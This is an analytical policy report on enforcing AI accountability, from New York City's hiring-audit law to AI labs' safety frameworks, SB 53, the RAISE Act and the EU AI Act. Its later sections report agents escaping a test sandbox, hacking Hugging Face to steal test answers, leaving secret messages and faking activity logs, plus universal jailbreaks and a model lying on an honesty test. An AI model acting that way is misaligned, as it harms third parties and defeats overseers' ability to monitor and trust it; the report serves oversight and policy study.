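DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had explained some of the difficulties to the City Council six months earlier. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), she said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and was taking an "education-first approach". She added that it had not received many complaints.

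The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, to consult the technology office, and to monitor whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It argued that its resources were limited, which is reasonable, and that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak argument because a department that mostly waits for complaints would have little evidence of non-compliance however common it was.

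In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York City, and Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The department soon sued a food delivery company over couriers' pay and won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the actions described in the law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026) involved Local Law 144.

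The city may come to rely less on complaints. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, so the city will find it harder to justify relying on complaints. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

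### Complaints, registers and random checks

Complaints work best when the victim can see the violation. A job seeker knows when an employment agency has charged her a fee, but she may never find out that an employer used software to reject her if the employer did not send the required notice. An employer that breaks the notice rule therefore also prevents most complaints about its missing audit.

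People who suspect a violation must then reach the right office. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75% never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help people who already know about a violation, but not those who don't know that an employer used a tool on them.

The city has no central collection of bias audits, so Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each one to the regulator, which would post them in a public register and keep the old versions. Anyone could then see which audits were out of date, and employers couldn't quietly replace one report with another. If the register had existed in 2024, the researchers could have identified the missing renewals in minutes.

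But a register of audits would contain only employers that admit the law covers them, and nobody has a list of the New York City employers that use hiring software to check it against. The US federal inventories are more useful because they also include systems that agencies consider low-risk. This let reporters see that the Energy Department had relabelled two of its systems, and that NASA hadn't completed a review of a system it described as properly safeguarded. Reporters could also name the departments that had published no update, because everyone knows which departments exist.

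New York City could build a more complete list of employers that use algorithmic assessment software by requiring each of them to register it and to give a short reason for any exemption they claim. Failing to register would then be a violation in itself, and investigators could check the stated reasons against employers' records. The requirement would burden many small firms with harmless tools, so the form would have to be very short. Some employers would still fail to register. The city already relies on its own agencies to report the AI tools they use (City & State New York, 2026), and a list compiled this way omits whatever its contributors don't report.

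Random checks are the only one of the three remedies that can measure evasion. The city would pick employers at random from all those advertising jobs, whether or not they had published anything, and ask each one what software it used and how much weight it gave the results. Detecting a problem would take only a small sample. If 10% of employers were using a covered tool without an audit, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. Estimating the rate would take a larger sample, and with 400 employers the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

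It is less clear whether the city has the power to conduct random checks. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively or demand documents. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The law lets the city's lawyers bring a case without waiting for a complaint, which supports the Comptroller, but it doesn't mention requiring employers to hand over records. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena power, though it discusses this alongside the city's consumer protection law. If that power also covers hiring tools, the city could begin random checks without new legislation.

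Software vendors could make the checks cheaper, because most employers lease their tools and vendors know who their customers are. However, Local Law 144 places duties only on employers and employment agencies, and many vendors are based outside the city's jurisdiction. The Comptroller's staff found another source of leads in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which sometimes name the companies that sell or use these tools. These leads would help the city choose whom to investigate but wouldn't replace a random sample, because they point to employers somebody already suspects.

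## Deciding whether an AI lab has followed its own safety framework

An AI developer writes its own safety framework, interprets it and can amend it. An employer in New York City, by contrast, can decide that the city's bias audit law doesn't cover its software, but it can't change the law. The developer also holds most of the evidence about whether it has followed the framework.

### How the frameworks arose

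Anthropic published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it described as "a living document". Making safeguards depend on a trigger saves a developer from paying for them before they are needed, but it also means nobody learns whether the developer will keep its commitments until keeping them becomes expensive.

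At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all since fallen short. The essay draws on the work of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has publicly accused several of these companies of breaking their own rules, so it is a critic's account. California, New York and the EU have based laws on these frameworks, so the wording of a developer's framework can now help decide whether the developer has broken the law.

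### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous trigger

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the lower of the two levels that call for safeguards. OpenAI wasn't sure the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

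Criminals could misuse a model like this, or the model could act against its developer's wishes, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. OpenAI introduced safeguards against misuse. The dispute is about safeguards against the model itself, known as misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with both in one row of a table, shortened here:

| Column | Entry for High cybersecurity capability |
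|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Risk | More and larger cyberattacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring could also undermine its ability to track every other risk |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

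Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a human directing it.

The Midas Project argued that High cyber capability triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI appeared not to have them. In the system card, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability came with long-range autonomy. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model hadn't shown such autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

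The wording favours the Midas Project. The requirement for misalignment safeguards already has one limit, that the internal deployment must be large-scale. OpenAI could have added autonomy as a second limit there, but mentioned it only when describing the risk.

The framework also lists a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously as one argument OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. A lack of autonomy was therefore a way to satisfy the requirement, since OpenAI would hardly have needed to list it if a lack of autonomy cancelled the requirement. The distinction matters because a developer that considers itself exempt can skip writing down the evidence it would otherwise have to provide for review.

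OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. The column heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it makes sense to read each safeguard as a response to the risk beside it. The misalignment risk in this row depends on autonomy. A reader with no stake in the dispute also had some doubt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the framework came out in 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability but added "probably".

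OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule, but outsiders could rely only on the published wording. OpenAI explained its intention in the same document that announced the model's risk level. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and that seems fair here too.

The narrower rule would also require measuring autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. The evidence in its system card was mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage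 attacks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, points out that OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, and so should have treated it as autonomous for the same reason. OpenAI could answer that it had never set a threshold for autonomy, which the framework lists as a subject for further research. But the safeguards would then depend on a condition that nobody could properly test, and OpenAI resolved that uncertainty in the way that required it to do less.

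If the safeguards were required, OpenAI probably hadn't met the standard. It wrote that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. Whether OpenAI followed its framework therefore depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards were required. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

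The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had worked independently for days, which seems to meet OpenAI's condition about autonomy. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now.

Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at that level, but he accepted that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not be severe enough. A model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given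 only a general goal, but people can disagree about what counts as novel or hardened. OpenAI didn't answer when Nolan asked whether the models had reached Critical, but promised a technical report after its review.

### Two frameworks at the same company

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, but OpenAI names the new document as its official framework under California's law. The two overlap, and the older one is stricter in several places.

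| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of cyber capability | Critical | Tier 3, defined in almost the same words |
| Consequence of reaching it | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| A model escaping human control | Misalignment safeguards for High cyber capability and large-scale internal deployment | Three "loss of control" tiers, mostly "exploratory", with no specific safeguard attached |
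| Publication | Tests in each tracked category and the reasons for deployment | "Details" of assessments, in system cards or other reports |

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring the new document. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and the governance framework explained how its practices fit the legal requirements.

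For cyberattacks, this is a reasonable reply. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and anyone who compares the definitions can see that this corresponds to tier 3. The missing tier is mostly a missing label. (The classification doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise to halt development either, because development could continue once the company had specified adequate safeguards.)

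The reply is weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category and a reader can't work out a loss-of-control tier from a cybersecurity rating. The framework tracks AI self-improvement and treats autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research topics.

But OpenAI promised less than the complaint implies. It promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish details of its assessments, but did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. One of the four risk categories, harmful manipulation, has no tiers. Omitting the tiers is therefore probably not a clear breach by itself. Failing to publish any details of a loss-of-control assessment would be more serious, because OpenAI wrote that it estimates this risk and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

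The governance framework commits OpenAI only to "appropriate" mitigations, so the company would not have had to adopt any particular safeguard even if it had published every tier. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had assigned a tier but would struggle to determine what the company then had to do.

Anthropic has also separated its legal document from its main framework. Gallagher reports that shortly before California's law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework that defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

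Companies have an understandable reason to keep a separate voluntary framework. Mowshowitz believes OpenAI violated its framework in the Codex case, but also notes that a penalty would punish the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A company that has watched such a case will want its lawyers to draft whatever it can be fined for breaking. A separate voluntary framework at least lets it keep publishing ambitious plans, but its most specific promises, which are the easiest to check, may then have the least legal force.

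### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's central commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

Gallagher quotes two explanations from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old rule would have forced Anthropic to accept a commercially devastating slowdown if a model crossed certain thresholds. He said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

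Kaplan argues that the rule might not reduce harm, because if one company pauses and its rivals don't, a less careful developer may produce the dangerous model at about the same time. The argument is plausible, but it could equally have been made in 2023, when Anthropic adopted the policy and already had competitors.

Karnofsky's argument applies to any strict rule that a company enforces on itself. If crossing a threshold has serious consequences for the company, the people who run the tests have a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Removing the consequences relieves that pressure. The company could also relieve it, while keeping the commitment in place, by giving the tests to someone who doesn't lose money if the model has crossed the threshold.

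Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted the change in July 2024. They argued that companies would easily discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher adds that current laws can't deal with this kind of failure, because they require a company to follow its framework but leave it free to weaken the framework first.

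Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends partly on timing. Suppose a framework requires a pause once a model can design a certain weapon. If the company deletes the rule in January and no model reaches that level until June, it hasn't broken the rule, because no model triggered the pause while the rule was in force. If tests in January had already shown the capability, the company would have broken the rule by not pausing, even if it then deleted the rule. The case is harder to judge if the company deletes the rule in January because it expects its next model to trigger the pause.

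Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic's change was closest to the difficult case, since the thresholds were near enough to put pressure on the company's decisions. Gallagher doesn't allege that Anthropic had already met the conditions for a pause, so on that evidence Anthropic didn't breach its framework. But the commitment was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold when pausing became expensive, and anyone who trusted the company for that reason lost that protection. Anthropic announced the change openly, which was honest and let critics respond, but didn't replace what they had lost.

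OpenAI's framework instead sets conditions in advance for relaxing its safeguards in response to competitors. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. One weakness is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions. Still, outsiders can compare its later decision with conditions it wrote before it knew which decision it would prefer.

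A developer should also announce a change before relying on it. OpenAI's governance framework allows it to publish material changes up to 30 days after making them, so it could release a model under rules that no outsider has read. The published list of changes may also be incomplete. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the change log in the 2025 version, and Zhu later found that developers' accounts of their revisions often left out material changes. OpenAI's explanation in the Codex case was worse timed than Anthropic's amendment, because it narrowed a rule that, on the more natural reading, already applied to the model.

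### Google, xAI and the companies' own reports

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument than OpenAI's wording did. In August 2025 xAI published a full framework, six months after the deadline it had accepted for its Seoul commitments. According to Gallagher, the framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company couldn't plausibly claim that the result was unclear, so it argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in models that act on their own, as coding models do.

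xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That met the rule by one percentage point. The score alone can't show whether xAI had made the model more honest in general or had trained it to do just well enough on this test.

Google may have missed a required evaluation. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was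 safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. That may be right, but a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance whichever model produced it. Given Google's second answer, the company may have done the required tests without publishing them. An outsider can establish that a report is missing much more easily than that a test was never done.

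Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 are different because the company reported them itself. The delay was three days, a minor failure that outsiders would probably never have discovered. Self-reports like this are useful, but they make comparisons between companies misleading. If Anthropic discloses three small breaches and a competitor discloses none, the competitor may have followed its framework perfectly, or may not have checked whether it did.

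Scorecards try to make comparisons fairer by applying the same criteria to every company. The Midas Project rated companies on their Seoul commitments and concluded that they had fallen short. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* also lists some strengths, including that many of the published policies, among them those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dealt with serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. That finding is about the written policies, and a company can earn credit for a thorough policy before carrying out any of it.

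Wang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric and public disclosures to score companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. Anyone can check the scores against the same disclosures, but the method measures follow-through only where companies publish what they do. If one company encrypts its models and says nothing, while another publishes a detailed encryption policy and doesn't follow it, the method would rank the second company higher. This error is likely to be largest for security measures, which companies have good reasons to keep private.

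None of this evidence shows how often companies follow their safety frameworks. Watchdogs look for failures, and a safeguard that a company quietly installs on time rarely attracts attention. Many conditional rules have also never been triggered, so companies have not yet had to follow them.

### When developers accept the cost

OpenAI did carry out the part of its framework that dealt with misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex, though this put some burden on its customers. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and asked people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 63% of the user prompts that the monitor flagged were false alarms, as were 76% of the flagged responses. OpenAI accepted these errors to catch more of the dangerous requests.

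Hired testers spent 1,375 hours testing OpenAI's safeguards for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably get a model to answer forbidden requests, and found six that worked on every example they were given. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because attackers would still face monitoring and account bans. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but lets the company decide whether they do, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure.

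In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model, which OpenAI said "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). A company that abandons a finished model loses sales and the work of building it. The decision is evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can stop a release, although outsiders can't check how strict the standard was or how far the model fell short.

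In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, so the delay didn't fulfill that commitment. It is still evidence against the strongest version of Hermle and Leicht's prediction, since Anthropic slowed down despite competitive pressure. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have ended it early without breaking a rule.

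## Laws that require AI labs to follow their frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, an AI developer that breaks its own safety framework may also be breaking California law. New York has passed a similar law, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their risks. The first serious test of California's law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI four months later, but under two much older laws.

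### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, places its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies when a model reaches them, how it protects its models from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

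The duty to comply matters most for follow-through because it makes a company's promises enforceable without requiring a regulator to approve every plan first. But it lets the company decide how much to promise. Suppose one company promises that outside hackers will attack each new model for 500 hours before release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both stop after 100 hours, only the first has clearly broken the law.

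A company can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law does not require anyone to approve the justification, so a company that replaces "we will stop training" with "we will consider stopping" could comply by adding a paragraph about its competitors. The requirement still has some value. Zhu found that developers often left material changes out of their own accounts of revisions, and a company that gave no reason for such a change would violate SB 53.

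SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes an exemption for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. For example, a company might announce that it ran every test in its framework when one team had skipped a test. If the executive who approved the announcement reasonably believed the tests were complete, the statement would be exempt, but the company would still have broken its framework.

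Legislators added that exemption while narrowing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also removed assessments of internally used models from the reports that companies must publish. Companies instead send summaries of these assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, so the public learns least about models a company hasn't released.

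A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if someone faces an imminent risk of death or injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the office or the Attorney General may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law.

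Because much of the evidence is inside companies, employees may be the best source of information about a breach. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so a contract tester who reports a disabled safeguard takes a greater risk than a protected employee would.

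Breaking SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The law requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had included annual third-party audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

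Without audits, even legislators can't easily tell whether the law is working. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Her remark suggests that seven months of published frameworks and confidential summaries hadn't given the responsible committee a way to find out, though it isn't evidence that companies are breaking the law.

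### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, before California enacted SB 53. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* found New York's bill stricter than California's in several respects. It had higher fines and would have required companies to report incidents that created only a potential for serious harm.

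Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that they occurred. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. This could give the state more expertise than relying on an attorney general who becomes involved only after something has gone wrong.

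### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

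The AI Act requires leading developers to assess and mitigate the risks of their models. The requirement for a written framework comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies may choose to sign. Nolan is therefore not strictly correct that the Act has made a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mandatory for these developers since August 2025. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance by other means.

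A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to write a framework, implement it, and give the European Commission's AI Office access to it. Before putting a model on the market, the company must also send the office a model report explaining the risks it found, how it mitigated them, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Officials can compare the report with the framework, but because the company writes both, they can find only the failures it has written down.

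Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Its evaluations could provide the evidence that the model report lacks.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
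| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new oversight office | European Commission |

### The attack on Hugging Face

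In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents were using to communicate inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 joined the attack.

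Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

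OpenAI could have intervened earlier. In a technical report published on 26 August, the company acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One sign was an alert from a security monitoring tool on 27 June, so at least one safeguard was working, but nobody responded adequately to it.

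OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the incident to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report could therefore establish much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety rules.

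#### Did the models reach "Critical"?

OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as "High" in cybersecurity. If any of the models had been rated "Critical", OpenAI's own promise would have required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project pointed out that the agents had worked independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

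It's still uncertain how severe the flaws were, so the attack doesn't prove that the model met every part of the definition. But Wildeford's demand for an explanation is reasonable either way. OpenAI wrote the threshold and had the logs, so it could have explained which part of the definition the model hadn't met.

On 18 August, OpenAI said that an upcoming system called Astra might have reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold and that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But a different unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face, so the announcement left open whether that model was also Critical and whether OpenAI should have halted its development in July.

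Whether OpenAI broke its promise would also depend on when it specified its safeguards. Suppose the model reached Critical on 10 July and OpenAI specified adequate safeguards on 10 August. OpenAI would break the promise if it kept developing the model between those dates, but it could continue afterwards even if it had not yet built the safeguards. To judge this, an outsider would need the test results, the date OpenAI specified the safeguards and a record of the work done in between.

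The promise to halt is also missing from the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53. If OpenAI broke the promise, the state might therefore struggle to show a breach of the law. The state could argue that this framework should be read together with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has called the foundation of its approach.

### Why California didn't require a report

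At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
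3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three. KQED concludes that the law also excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is defensible, but the law's wording doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, but according to METR's account of the incident, the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If that was an attempt to deceive OpenAI's monitors, the exclusion may not apply, and it would then be difficult to decide whether the agents'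 behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A confidential report to the state would have added little in this case, because Hugging Face discovered the attack and both companies announced it within weeks. The reporting duty matters more when the victim never notices an attack, or when nobody outside the developer is harmed. Mission Local mentions a previously undisclosed incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and SB 53 didn't cover that either.

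Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and he and Calvin both regret Newsom's veto. Both had backed that stronger bill, and Wiener was running for Congress at the time, but their criticism of SB 53's narrow reporting rule is sound. If companies must report a loss of control only when it causes injury, the state won't learn about near misses, which would help it prevent the first serious injury. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. The Office of Emergency Services added that the law wasn't intended to make companies report every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

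OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but it changed its position after the attack. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco.

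In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, though some of the facts behind them come from OpenAI.

| Subject | What the state alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Acknowledged missing several signs |
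| Number of incidents | OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but disclosed 27 incidents publicly | Says it has published detailed technical and independent reports |
| Safeguards | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment | Says it has added isolation, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring |
| Investigation | OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages | Says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so |

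The figures of 80 incidents and 27 disclosed incidents come from the state's complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the 27 are all among the 80, the public didn't know about at least 50 others. This is evidence that outsiders can't judge a developer's safety record from the incidents it chooses to publish. The total alone doesn't show how dangerous the tests were, because the undisclosed incidents may include trivial ones, such as an agent visiting a website it wasn't supposed to use.

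The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by withholding details of the full set of incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, even an attorney general with a subpoena has struggled to get the records needed to check OpenAI's promises.

OpenAI's main reply, from spokesperson Drew Pusateri, was that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's competitors have disclosed similar incidents, so this is a fair objection to whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

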